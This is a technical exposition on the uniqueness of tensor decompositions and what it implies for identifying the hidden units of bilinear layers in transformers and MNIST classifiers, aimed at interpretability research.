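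If n is larger than 2r, F₁ isn't invertible, but its columns span a space of dimension 2r that contains all the input vectors of both layers. Restricting F₁ and F₂ to this space reduces the problem to the case n = 2r. With more than two outputs, we can replace F₁ and F₂ with two random combinations of all the slices, as for the weight tensor. So when 2r ≤ n, a layer is identifiable if its input vectors are independent and no two of its output vectors are parallel, and both conditions can be checked from the weights.

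### Known results on block terms

Signal processing researchers have studied a more general version of the problem. They write a tensor as a sum of block terms a ⊗ E, also called terms of multilinear rank (1, L, L), where a is a vector and E is a matrix of rank L. The CP decomposition is the case L = 1, and a layer of products has L = 2. Block terms allow E to be any matrix of rank L, whereas S_a is symmetric, so not all of the theorems apply to the layer.

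A deterministic theorem applies to symmetric matrices as long as they satisfy its conditions. If the decomposition is unique among all block terms, it is also unique among those with symmetric matrices. One such theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer quote from earlier work, covers the case 2r ≤ n above. It also allows the terms to have different ranks, which one can find by counting how often each eigenvalue occurs. A hidden unit that is a square contributes its eigenvalue once instead of twice, so one doesn't need to know in advance which units are squares.

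Another theorem they quote is a version of Kruskal's. It replaces the k-rank of the input vectors with the k′-rank, the largest k such that the vectors of any k units are all linearly independent. For a layer of products, let k′ be this number for the pairs w_a, v_a. If

2r + 2 ≤ k_P + 2k′

then the function determines the output vectors. If the output vectors are also linearly independent, it determines the whole decomposition. For almost all weights, k′ is the smaller of r and n/2, rounded down. With an even number of inputs and at least as many outputs as hidden units, this identifies up to n − 2 units, nearly twice as many as before. With fewer outputs than hidden units, the theorem still gives a partial result. For 100 inputs and 20 outputs, it covers the output vectors of up to 59 units but not their input vectors.

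Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that for almost all block terms with n × n matrices of rank two, the decomposition is unique if r is at most m and at most (n − 2)². The theorem assumes matrices without symmetry and, as with squares, doesn't carry over to symmetric ones. With 10 inputs and 64 outputs, it would allow 64 units, but the space of quadratic forms in 10 variables has only 55 dimensions, too few for 64 units.

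Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, also gives conditions for almost all complex block terms without symmetry. For square slices and L = 2, most of these conditions also require 2r ≤ n. The exception is a statement that two terms are unique when there are at least two outputs and a condition on the parameter count holds. For L = 2, the only square slices this adds are 3 × 3, but the statement can't be right for them, because the determinant argument from the example doesn't need symmetry. Two general 3 × 3 matrices of rank two therefore also have a third combination of rank two.

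### More outputs than hidden units

When there are at least as many outputs as hidden units, uniqueness depends only on the space spanned by the S_a, and a geometric argument determines whether it holds for almost every width. The products form a set of dimension 2n − 1, because w and v have 2n entries in total and multiplying one by a nonzero constant while dividing the other by it doesn't change the product. This set lies in the space of quadratic forms, which has dimension n(n + 1)/2.

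Ballico, Bernardi and colleagues (2011), in *Grassmann Secants, Identifiability, and Linear Systems of Tensors*, use the fact that a space spanned by a few general points of such a set contains no other points of it, apart from multiples. For products, their result gives uniqueness for almost all weights if m ≥ r and

r < (n − 1)(n − 2)/2

With 100 inputs, this covers up to 4,850 hidden units. But if r exceeds (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1, which is 4,852 here, comparing dimensions shows, as with squares, that the space spanned by the S_a contains infinitely many other products. This upper limit applies for any number of outputs.

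For three inputs the upper limit is two units, and the layer at the start of this section has two. At the limit, the number of other products in the space is usually finite but not zero.

### More hidden units than inputs and outputs

Most bilinear layers in language models have more hidden units than outputs, so the result of Ballico and colleagues doesn't cover them. A bound for these layers follows from two general theorems in algebraic geometry. The first shows that for almost all weights, the layer's tensor has finitely many rank decompositions, and the second then shows that it has only one. Both theorems hold over the complex numbers.

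The function tensor has D = m·n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, and each unit has N = m + 2n − 2 adjustable numbers after rescaling. A set of r units can have finitely many alternatives only if rN ≤ D, which means r is at most D/N.

Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of Invariant Secant Varieties*, prove that a large class of decompositions comes close to this limit. Applied to products, their theorem says that for

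r ≤ D/N − N

the functions that r units can compute form a set of the full dimension rN. The theorem has several hypotheses, and a layer of products satisfies all of them:

- The terms p ⊗ S must form a set defined by polynomial equations and closed under scaling. Over the complex numbers, a symmetric matrix is a product exactly when its rank is at most two, so setting suitable determinants to zero defines the set.
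- The set must not split into two smaller sets of this kind. It doesn't, because a single polynomial formula in p, w and v produces all the terms.
- Some group of linear changes must map terms to terms. Invertible changes of the input and output coordinates do this, since they turn a product of projections into another product of projections.
- These changes must not preserve any subspace of function tensors except zero and the whole space. Rescaling the inputs and outputs separately isolates a single monomial, such as x₁x₂ in output 1, from any nonzero tensor in the subspace. Substitutions such as x₂ → x₂ + x₁, together with reorderings and changes of the outputs, then generate all the other monomials.

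The proof is short and shows why N appears twice in the bound. Small changes to one unit's weights move the function tensor in N independent directions, which span the unit's tangent space. By Terracini's lemma, the set of functions has dimension rN if, for r general units, no unit's tangent space shares a nonzero direction with the span of the others.

When random units are added one at a time, the dimension of the overlap between a new unit's tangent space and the span of the earlier units' tangent spaces never decreases. Suppose this dimension is positive and stays the same after one more unit. Then replacing the earlier units one by one doesn't change the overlap, so some nonzero directions belong to the span for every general choice of units. These directions form a subspace that all changes of coordinates preserve, and the only nonzero subspace with this property is the whole space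 of function tensors.

Once an overlap appears, it must therefore grow with every new unit until the tangent spaces fill the whole space. Filling the space takes at most N further units, because the overlap can't be larger than one tangent space. But it takes at least D/N units in total, so there is no overlap among the first D/N − N units.

### From finitely many alternatives to one

Full dimension still allows isolated alternatives, such as the three pairs of units at the start of this section. Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, prove that isolated alternatives disappear if there is room for one more unit. In the notation used here, r general terms are unique if

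- (r + 1)N ≤ D;
- the functions of r + 1 units form a set of dimension (r + 1)N;
- a general term shares its tangent space with only finitely many others, up to scale.

They also assume that the terms don't all lie in a smaller subspace. This holds because the changes of coordinates would preserve such a subspace.

Uniqueness can fail when there is no room for another unit. Massarenti and Mella give the example of polynomials of degree six in three variables, where a general sum of nine sixth powers has exactly two decompositions. The space of these polynomials has 28 dimensions, so there is room for nine powers, which have 27 adjustable numbers, but not for ten, which have 30.

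For products, the result of Blomenhofer and Casarotti guarantees the first two conditions if r + 1 ≤ D/N − N. The condition on tangent spaces takes a separate argument. At the unit p(w·x)(v·x), the tangent directions are all the functions

p′(w·x)(v·x) + p[(w·x)(v′·x) + (w′·x)(v·x)]

where p′, w′ and v′ can be any vectors. Suppose there are at least two outputs, and combine them with a vector u. If u is orthogonal to p, the second part vanishes and only multiples of (w·x)(v·x) remain. If u isn't orthogonal to p, the result is a space of dimension 2n − 1. The tangent space therefore shows which vectors u are orthogonal to p, which determines p up to scale. Combining the outputs with one of these vectors then gives the product. So no two units share a tangent space unless they are multiples of each other, and the condition holds.

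With one output, no nonzero u is orthogonal to p. The tangent space consists of all functions (w·x)(v′·x) + (w′·x)(v·x), and replacing w and v with any two independent vectors in their plane gives the same space. Infinitely many products therefore share this tangent space, so the condition fails.

A one-output layer with two or more units is never identified. Massarenti and Mella prove a more general result. If each term is a sum of two simpler terms, such as squares, the simpler terms can be regrouped into a different decomposition. They use the same idea to show that their theorem needs the tangent condition. Their example is a sum of four eleventh powers of linear forms in two variables, which meets the theorem's other conditions but can be split into two pairs in three ways.

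Together, the two theorems imply that almost all layers of products with at least two outputs are identified if

r ≤ D/N − N − 1

Neither paper states this bound for bilinear layers, but Blomenhofer and Casarotti apply their theorem to sums of products of three or more linear projections, where one output can be enough for uniqueness.

For 100 inputs and 100 outputs, D is 505,000 and N is 298, so the bound is 1,395. The results compare as follows:

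| Source | Condition for a layer of products | Weights it covers | Largest r for 100 inputs and 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 2r ≤ n | All with independent input vectors and no parallel output vectors | 50 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 2r + 2 ≤ k_P + 2k′ | All with independent output vectors | 98 |
| Ballico and colleagues | r ≤ m and r < (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | Almost all | 100 |
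| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella | r ≤ D/N − N − 1 | Almost all | 1,395 |
| Counting, as an upper limit | r ≤ D/N | | 1,694 |

The bound covers 82% of the widths that counting allows. It is far above 149, the limit of Kruskal's theorem for a weight tensor of this size, even though identification from the outputs is the harder requirement. With n inputs and n outputs, the bound grows roughly as n²/6, so the share it covers increases with size. With 768 of each, it allows more than 96,000 units.

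The bound is weaker for small layers. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, it allows no units until there are 17 of each, and then it allows only three, while the eigenvalue argument allows eight. A computer calculation can cover some of the missing cases. Comon and colleagues describe how to check the dimension of such a set by picking random terms and computing the dimension of the span of their tangent spaces. As with the Jacobian of a stack, one successful choice is enough. With eight inputs and eight outputs, a successful check for 13 units would show that almost all layers with 12 units are identified.

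The formula also gives poor bounds when there are very many outputs, because N grows with m. For 100 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the bound is negative. But adding outputs can't make a unique decomposition non-unique. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* proves this for layers whose units are powers of a projection, and the argument carries over to products. If some of the outputs determine the products, the products must be linearly independent, so a linear system uniquely determines their weights to every other output. We can therefore apply the bound to 802 of the 5,000 outputs, which is about the best choice, and get 3,049 units. Since there are more outputs than hidden units in this case, the result of Ballico and colleagues gives an even better bound.

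The two general theorems don't provide a test for particular weights or a practical way to compute the units. If a trained layer has more hidden units than the deterministic theorems allow, the general theorems don't establish whether its weights are among the exceptions.

### From complex to real weights

The bound is for complex weights, while a neural network's weights are real. Real weights are a special case of complex weights, so if no complex layer is an alternative to a given real layer, no real layer is either.

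The bound applies to almost all real layers, even though real weights have measure zero among complex weights. The exceptional weights all satisfy a single polynomial equation whose coefficients are not all zero. Such a polynomial can't be zero for all real values of its variables, so some real weights don't satisfy the equation, and those that do have measure zero among the real weights.

Mathematicians have used this step from complex to real numbers for many kinds of tensors. *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* (2016) proves it for three-index tensors with fewer terms than a generic tensor needs. *On complex and real identifiability of tensors* (2018) adds that when complex decompositions are generically unique, the only decomposition of a general real tensor consists entirely of real terms.

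For products, it is safer to argue from the weights, as above, than from the set of real terms. Comon and colleagues prove a version for parameters, but it assumes that the formula for a term produces every real point of the set of terms. Real products don't satisfy this assumption. For example, the function x₁² + x₂² has a matrix of rank two and factors as (x₁ + ix₂)(x₁ − ix₂), where i is the square root of −1, but no hidden unit with real weights computes it.

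The converse is false, because a real tensor can have several complex decompositions of which only one is real. *Real identifiability vs complex identifiability* (2016) finds open sets of real symmetric tensors with this property. A layer too wide to be unique among complex layers might therefore still be identified for one positive-measure set of real weights and not for another.

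## A transformer layer with a hidden width of 8/3 or 4 times its input

A transformer passes vectors of one fixed length d between its layers, so a bilinear layer inside it has d inputs and d outputs. The hidden width is usually a fixed multiple of d. Shazeer used a multiple of 8/3, which gives a bilinear layer's three matrices 8d² weights in total, as many as the two matrices of an ordinary layer with 4d hidden units.

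Pearce and colleagues kept the factor of four instead. Their TinyStories model has 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units per layer. Their two web-text models follow the GPT-2 architecture, and the parameter counts indicate the same factor. A model with 12 layers of 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, plus attention and separate input and output embeddings for 32,000 tokens, has about 162 million weights, which is the size they report. With 2,048 hidden units per layer, it would have only 134 million. The same calculation for the 16-layer model gives 1,024 inputs and 4,096 hidden units.

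| Model | Truly bilinear? | Inputs | Hidden units | Hidden units per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's bilinear transformer | Yes | 768 | 2,048 | 2.67 |
| Pearce and colleagues, 6 layers | Yes | 512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Pearce and colleagues, 12 layers | Yes | 768 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Pearce and colleagues, 16 layers | Yes | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | No, SwiGLU | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 |

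This section uses Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, only to show typical widths in a larger model. Its layers aren't bilinear, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply to them.

A gated model can be made bilinear by fine-tuning, though. SwiGLU passes one of its two projections through the function z · sigmoid(βz), normally with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always 1/2, so the function is z/2 and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B while lowering β to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy fine-tuned without changing β, and the gap was still shrinking. This procedure doesn't change the hidden width, so a converted model keeps the width its designers chose for SwiGLU.

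Some recent models have much narrower layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one wide layer with many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3 (2024), each expert has 2,048 hidden units, fewer than half its 7,168 inputs. If such an expert were bilinear, the eigenvalue method for products could recover its units from its outputs. That method can't handle the wider layers, which the rest of this section covers.

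### Why the simple tests fail

Kruskal's limit for generic weight tensors is (3d − 2)/2 hidden units, where d is the number of inputs. This is 1,151 hidden units for 768 inputs and 6,143 for 4,096. A hidden width of 8/3 or 4 times the input is well above the limit for any d.

Domanov and De Lathauwer have a better bound for weight tensors. For a layer with d inputs and d outputs it is

r ≤ 2d − 1 − √d

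or 1,507 hidden units for 768 inputs and 8,127 for 4,096. This is an improvement of almost a third, but it is still less than two hidden units per input.

Both theorems limit r to a value that grows linearly with d. Kruskal's condition requires 2r + 2 to be at most the sum of three k-ranks, each of which is at most d, so r can be at most 3d/2 − 1. Domanov and De Lathauwer's argument uses determinants of square blocks of the weight matrices. These blocks have r − d + 2 rows and the matrices have only d, so r can be at most 2d − 2. Both limits are below 2d, so neither theorem applies to a hidden width of 8d/3 or 4d, however large d is.

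None of this is evidence that the decomposition isn't unique, since a layer that fails both conditions could go either way.

### Counting parameters

To see what the true limit might be, compare the number of unknowns with the number of equations. A term p ⊗ w ⊗ v contains 3d numbers, and rescaling removes two of them. The weight tensor has d³ entries. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, show that uniqueness for almost all weights is impossible unless

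r ≤ d³/(3d − 2)

which is roughly d²/3. If r is larger, a typical tensor has infinitely many decompositions.

This limit grows with the square of d. Doubling d multiplies the number of equations by eight, because the tensor doubles in all three directions, but it doubles the 3d unknowns in each hidden unit, so the limit quadruples. Transformer designers only double the hidden width when they double d. The limit is 256 hidden units per input at d = 768 and 1,365 at d = 4,096, while real layers have around three or four.

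Chiantini and Ottaviani cite a result of Strassen and Lickteig that almost every complex d × d × d tensor needs d³/(3d − 2) terms, rounded up, except when d = 3. For d = 768 this is 196,779 terms. A layer with 2,048 hidden units therefore produces a very unusual tensor, with about 1% of the typical rank, and it would be surprising if such a tensor could be written with so few terms in two different ways.

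Uniqueness can fail for small tensors, however, even when they have more entries than unknowns. A weight tensor with four inputs, four outputs and six hidden units has 64 entries and 60 unknowns, but Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that almost all such tensors have exactly two decompositions.

### From counting to a proof

Proofs that go further than Kruskal's theorem often look at tangent spaces, as the proof for product units did. For a term p ⊗ w ⊗ v of the weight tensor, the tangent space consists of all tensors

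p′ ⊗ w ⊗ v + p ⊗ w′ ⊗ v + p ⊗ w ⊗ v′

where p′, w′ and v′ can be any vectors.

Suppose a typical weight tensor has two different decompositions into r terms. By Terracini's lemma, the tangent spaces of the first r terms span all the directions in which the tensor can move while remaining a sum of r terms. Small changes to the second r terms also keep the tensor a sum of r terms, so their tangent spaces must lie in the same span. If the span contains no other tangent spaces, there can't be a second decomposition.

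Conveniently, it is enough to find one layer that passes this test. Chiantini and Ottaviani show that almost all layers of the same shape then pass it too. The layer can be as special as we like, for example

y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂², y₃ = x₃²

Its three terms are e_i ⊗ e_i ⊗ e_i, where e_i is the i-th coordinate vector. Changing one of the three vectors in term i affects only entries with at least two indices equal to i. So the three tangent spaces together span the tensors that are zero in the six positions where all three indices differ, such as (1, 2, 3).

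Let p ⊗ w ⊗ v be any term whose tangent space lies in this span. The tangent space includes e₁ ⊗ w ⊗ v, whose entries at (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) are w₂v₃ and w₃v₂, so both products must be zero. The same argument with e₂ and e₃ shows that w_j v_k = 0 whenever j and k are different, so w and v must be multiples of the same coordinate vector. Varying w instead of p shows that p is also a multiple of it. The term is therefore one of the original three, up to scale, and almost all weight tensors with three inputs, three outputs and three hidden units have a unique decomposition.

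Kruskal's theorem already covers this case, but the values of r that the tangent-space test can handle are not capped at a multiple of d. It is hard to find a layer that passes the test when r is large. Chiantini and Ottaviani do this by induction. They split the outputs into two halves and have each unit write to only one of them. Restricting the tensor to one half of the outputs makes it half as large. The units that write to that half keep their full tangent spaces, and the others contribute only the directions p′ ⊗ w ⊗ v. They can then split again, along the outputs or either input index, until the tensors are small enough for a computer to check.

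With 2^α the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the smallest dimension of the tensor, and 2^β the same for the next smallest, they get uniqueness for almost all weights if

r ≤ 2^(α + β − 2)

For 768 inputs and outputs, both powers are 512 and the bound is 512²/4 = 65,536. For 4,096, the bound is 4,096²/4 = 4,194,304. Both bounds are far larger than the hidden width of any layer in the table above.

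### How close the theorems come to the limit

Because the bound rounds down to powers of two, it is rather crude. A layer with 512 inputs gets the same 65,536 as one with 768. Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, prove uniqueness for almost all weights up to

r ≤ d³/(3d − 2) − d

The theorem covers all but the last d widths allowed by the limit from counting. At d = 768, it covers 196,010 of the 196,778 possible widths. Strassen proved the same bound in 1983 for tensors whose largest dimension is odd, so even dimensions such as 768 and 4,096 required the newer proof.

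The proof chooses units whose v_a are all zero in one input coordinate, say the last. Changing v_a can make that coordinate nonzero, which changes the last slice of the tensor by a multiple of p_a ⊗ w_a. If the span of the units' tangent spaces contained the tangent space of another term p ⊗ w ⊗ v, the last slices of the tensors in that span would include p ⊗ w. But the span of few enough general rank-one matrices contains no other rank-one matrices, up to scale, so p ⊗ w must be a multiple of one of the p_a ⊗ w_a. A further step rules out a term that differs only in v.

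For small tensors, computer calculations establish uniqueness at most of the remaining widths. Domanov and De Lathauwer list the results that Chiantini and Ottaviani obtained this way. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the decomposition is unique for up to 32 hidden units. Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to 14, and counting gives an upper limit of 35. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014), in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, later checked every tensor size with fewer than 15,000 entries, which includes layers with up to 24 inputs and as many outputs. They found that, apart from a short list of exceptions, almost all tensors of these sizes have a unique decomposition at every rank below the generic one.

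These results are mostly about complex tensors, but they also hold for almost all real weights, for the same reason the product bound does. Decompositions are therefore normally unique almost up to the limit from counting, and the four-input example with two decompositions is an exception.

### What this means for the function

The function tensor has only d · d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, about half as many as the weight tensor. Each product unit still has 3d − 2 adjustable numbers, so the limit from counting also falls by about half, to roughly d²/6.

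The bound for product units from the previous section, which combines the theorems of Blomenhofer and Casarotti and Massarenti and Mella, is just 3d − 1 below this limit. It allows 96,214 hidden units for 768 inputs and about 2.79 million for 4,096. Here are all the limits together:

| | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden width** | | |
| 8/3 of the input, rounded | 2,048 | 10,923 |
| 4 times the input | 3,072 | 16,384 |
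| **Largest r for a unique weight tensor** | | |
| Kruskal | 1,151 | 6,143 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 1,507 | 8,127 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | 65,536 | 4,194,304 |
| Bocci and colleagues | 196,010 | 5,589,219 |
| Limit from counting | 196,778 | 5,593,315 |
| **Largest r for a function that identifies product units** | | |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella | 96,214 | 2,785,053 |
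| Limit from counting | 98,517 | 2,797,340 |

The simple test fails for a transformer layer, but for almost all weights the function still determines the hidden units. Shazeer's layer could be 46 times as wide and still be within the bound, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and four hidden units per input could be 169 times as wide. The models of Pearce and colleagues with 512 inputs have 2,048 hidden units, and the bound allows 42,298. Those with 1,024 inputs have 4,096 hidden units, and the bound allows 171,976.

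The bound would still cover the 2,048 hidden units if the layer had only 120 inputs and 120 outputs. In Shazeer's layer, the function tensor provides about 48 equations for every unknown.

Four hidden units per input is too many for a small layer. With 22 inputs and 22 outputs, 88 hidden units have 88 × 64 = 5,632 adjustable numbers, but the function tensor has only 5,566 entries, so the units can't be unique. From 23 inputs on, counting no longer rules out four hidden units per input, and from 41 on, the theorem guarantees that almost all such layers are identified. For 23 to 40 inputs, one could try a computer calculation. A toy model used to test an interpretability method may therefore have a layer with the same proportions as a transformer layer but without a unique set of hidden units.

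Blomenhofer and Casarotti's paper also fills most of a gap that remained for layers of squares. For 768 inputs and outputs, the bounds of Domanov and De Lathauwer for such layers reached only 1,496 hidden units, out of 147,744 that counting allows. Blomenhofer and Casarotti prove a bound for a family of tensors that includes Σ p_a ⊗ w_a ⊗ w_a. A square unit has 2d − 1 adjustable numbers, and the bound is

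r ≤ d²(d + 1)/(2(2d − 1)) − 2d

which is 146,208 for d = 768. So if the architecture forces W and V to be equal, almost all layers of transformer width are identified among layers of squares, again with a lot of room to spare.

### Knowing that the units are unique is not the same as finding them

Interpretability researchers usually have a bilinear layer's weights, which already give a decomposition of its tensor. If that decomposition is unique, the hidden units in the weights are the only possible ones, so it doesn't matter whether an efficient algorithm exists for finding them.

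It does matter to someone who can only run the layer. If the layer has 768 inputs, they can determine its function tensor by running it on 295,296 well-chosen input vectors, but splitting that tensor into 2,048 products is hard.

The methods described so far that come with a proof of efficiency all stop short of these widths. With 768 inputs, the eigenvalue method for products can find up to 384 units. Even with access to the weight tensor, the eigenvalue method would work only up to 768 units, and the polynomial-time algorithm from September 2026 only up to 1,151. The theorems for wider layers show that a second decomposition would lead to a contradiction, but they don't provide an algorithm for finding the first. Uniqueness therefore leaves open whether finding the decomposition is feasible for typical weights.

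One could train a second layer with 2,048 hidden units to reproduce the outputs of the first. Gradient descent may get stuck, so this isn't guaranteed to succeed, but uniqueness makes success easy to recognise. Bocci and colleagues point out that many decomposition algorithms converge to some decomposition, and that a uniqueness theorem then guarantees it is the right one. If both layers have the same number of hidden units and compute exactly the same function, and the first layer isn't one of the exceptions, then the two must have the same hidden units.

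Checking that a particular layer is not an exception is a separate problem, because the conditions of Kruskal and of Lovitz and Petrov can't hold at these widths. The algorithm of Chiantini and colleagues can certify that a specific decomposition is unique in some cases where Kruskal's theorem doesn't apply, as long as one can also show that the tensor is a nonsingular point of the set of tensors of that rank, which roughly means that the set is smooth there. They use it to prove that a 5 × 5 × 5 tensor of rank seven has only one decomposition, while Kruskal's theorem applies only up to rank six for tensors of that size.

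As Domanov and De Lathauwer describe it, the calculation for almost all weights requires finding the kernel of a matrix with one row per tensor entry and one column per weight. They note that such calculations quickly become infeasible as the problem grows. For Shazeer's layer, the matrix would have 453 million rows and 4.7 million columns.

A weaker check may be feasible for a trained layer of this size. If the tangent directions of all the product units are linearly independent, apart from the two redundant directions per unit that come from rescaling, then no continuous family of alternative layers passes through these weights. To test this, a computer doesn't need to store the tangent directions, which have 227 million entries each. The inner product of two of them depends only on inner products between vectors of length 768. For example, two directions that each change only an output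 vector have the inner product

(p′_a · p′_b) × ½[(w_a · w_b)(v_a · v_b) + (w_a · v_b)(v_a · w_b)]

An iterative method can find the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of all these inner products using only multiplications of that matrix by vectors. Each multiplication can be done with ordinary products of matrices no larger than 2,048 × 2,048. The layer passes if the only zero eigenvalues are the 4,096 that rescaling produces. This would be numerical evidence rather than a proof and, as with the Jacobian of a stack, it couldn't rule out isolated alternative decompositions.

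## An image classifier with ten outputs

A classifier needs only one output per class, often far fewer than its inputs or hidden units. Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. An embedding matrix E maps the 784 pixel values to a vector x of 512 numbers. A bilinear layer with 512 hidden units then computes 512 products from x, and a final matrix, which serves as P, combines them into ten scores, one per digit. So n = r = 512 and m = 10.

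The embedding adds another ambiguity. The scores depend on E, W and V only through the products WE and VE, so for any invertible matrix A, we can replace E with AE, W with WA⁻¹ and V with VA⁻¹ without changing the scores. The vectors Eᵀw_a and Eᵀv_a, which give a unit's weights on the pixels, don't depend on A, so they are the ones to compare between models.

Kruskal's condition is easy to meet when the layer has as many hidden units as inputs, here 512. The k-ranks must add up to at least 2 × 512 + 2 = 1,026, and random weights give 10 + 512 + 512 = 1,034. The condition is also easy to check for trained weights. W and V are square, so their k-ranks are 512 exactly when they are invertible. If both are invertible, the condition holds as long as no two output vectors are parallel.

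The results covered so far don't settle whether the function determines the units. The eigenvalue method for products works for up to 256 units. The version of Kruskal's theorem for products determines the output vectors of up to 260 units, but not their input vectors. The general bound, which combines the theorems of Blomenhofer and Casarotti and of Massarenti and Mella, covers only up to 239 units, while counting parameters doesn't rule out uniqueness for up to 1,272. A larger model wouldn't help, because with ten outputs the general bound grows only about half as fast as n.

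### Testing the rank of the Jacobian

By the theorem of Massarenti and Mella, almost all layers with 512 units are identified if the functions that layers with 513 units can compute form a set of full dimension. A computer could check this by choosing random weights for 513 units and finding the rank of the function tensor's Jacobian. The Jacobian has 1,313,280 rows, one per independent entry of the tensor, and 513 × 1,034 = 530,442 columns, one per weight. Each unit's weights can be rescaled in two independent ways without changing the function, so the rank is at most 513 × 1,032 = 529,416, and the set has full dimension if the rank reaches this maximum.

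If the matrix has rank at least R for one choice of weights, it has rank at least R for almost every choice. A matrix has rank at least R exactly when some R × R block has a nonzero determinant, and here that determinant is a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial that is nonzero for one choice of weights can be zero only on a set of measure zero.

A failure proves nothing, since the choice of weights may have been unlucky. Chiantini and colleagues ran a similar calculation for ordinary CP decompositions, using whole numbers modulo the prime 127 to avoid rounding errors. A determinant that is nonzero modulo 127 can't be zero, but a nonzero determinant such as 254 can be zero modulo 127, so a failure may also come from the choice of prime. For some tensors with only two slices, a few attempts with 127 weren't always enough, so they switched to the prime 8,191.

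Their largest tensors had 15,000 entries. The classifier's function tensor has almost 90 times as many, and its Jacobian has about 700 billion. However, the weights in a successful test don't have to be random, and for a convenient choice we can work out the rank by hand.

The construction uses only six of the ten outputs, arranged in three pairs, and divides the 513 units into three groups of 171. Each group writes only to its own pair of outputs, and no two units in a group have parallel output vectors. The input vectors are random. The rank is full if every small weight change that leaves the function the same to first order only rescales vectors within units.

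For the first pair of outputs, changing a unit in the first group adds terms with a factor of w_a·x or v_a·x. The other 342 units have no weights to these outputs yet, so to first order each can add only a new output weight times its product (w_b·x)(v_b·x). On inputs where all 342 projections in the first group are zero, only the products of the other units remain. These inputs form a space of 512 − 342 = 170 dimensions. The space of quadratic forms on it has 170 × 171/2 = 14,535 dimensions, so 342 random products are linearly independent, and all the new output weights must be zero.

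That leaves the first group by itself. Its 342 input vectors are linearly independent, so we can use their projections as coordinates. A mixed term such as (w_a·x)(w_b·x) can come only from unit a, multiplied by p_a, and from unit b, multiplied by p_b. Since p_a and p_b aren't parallel, the two contributions cancel only if both are zero. No other unit in the group can cancel a change to (w_a·x)(v_a·x), a square of w_a·x or v_a·x, or a product of either with a coordinate outside the group. The only remaining freedom is rescaling. The same argument works for the other two pairs.

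So almost all layers with 512 inputs, 512 hidden units and six outputs are identified, and they remain identified when outputs are added, so the result also holds for the ten scores. With all ten outputs grouped into five pairs, the same construction covers up to 1,169 hidden units, close to the limit of 1,272 from counting parameters.

This doesn't prove anything about a particular trained classifier. Pearce and colleagues used a strong weight decay of 1.0 for up to 100 epochs. With their learning rate and batch size, the contribution of a unit that received no gradient would shrink to roughly 1% of its original size over the longest runs. If a unit vanishes completely, the layer is no longer identified, because another unit could be split in half to fill the empty place without changing the tensor.

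### What the predicted probabilities reveal

The classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(y_i) by the sum of e^(y_j) over all ten digits. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. With three classes, for example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5.

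The added number can be different for each image. For instance, adding t_a to all ten entries of p_a adds t_a(w_a·x)(v_a·x) to every score, which does not change the probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores. Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore recover nine independent differences, such as y₁ − y₁₀ to y₉ − y₁₀, so for them the classifier is effectively a layer with nine outputs.

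| | Ten scores | Nine differences |
|---|---|---|
| Independent entries of the function tensor | 1,313,280 | 1,181,952 |
| Adjustable numbers per unit after rescaling | 1,032 | 1,031 |
| **Largest r for a unique weight tensor** | | |
| Kruskal | 516 | 515 |
| **Largest r for a function that identifies product units** | | |
| Eigenvalue method | 256 | 256 |
| Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella | 239 | 114 |
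| Outputs in pairs, as above | 1,169 | 947 |
| Limit from counting | 1,272 | 1,146 |

Losing one output halves the general bound but hardly changes the other bounds. The three-group argument needs only six outputs, so for almost all weights the probabilities still determine the 512 products, though they determine each output vector only up to adding the same number to all its entries.

With four classes or fewer, the probabilities can't identify 512 hidden units, because they provide at most three independent outputs, and by counting, three outputs allow at most 384 units. With seven or more classes, the probabilities identify the units for almost all weights. The argument above doesn't decide the cases of five and six classes.

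A classifier with two classes has only one score difference, so it is in effect a layer with one output. If such a layer has at least two hidden units, they can never be identified from its function. Pearce and colleagues trained a two-class model on a task from a public interpretability challenge. It had to answer "True" if an MNIST image was similar to either a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. They decomposed the score for "True" minus the score for "False" and consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. Its eigenvector was enough to perform the task. One eigenvector can detect both the image and its negative because the projection onto it is squared, so a strong match of either sign gives a large value. They found the algorithm even though the layer's hidden units could not be identified from its function.

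### The experiments on handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues computed a separate set of eigenvectors for each digit's score in the ten-digit classifiers. The top eigenvectors often look like pieces of the digit. For a 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part.

To see whether different training runs learn the same patterns, they trained five models at each of six sizes, from 30 to 1,000. They then compared eigenvectors of the same rank between models of the same size and averaged the cosine similarity over all digits. For the top eigenvector, the average was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size, and similarity was generally higher between larger models.

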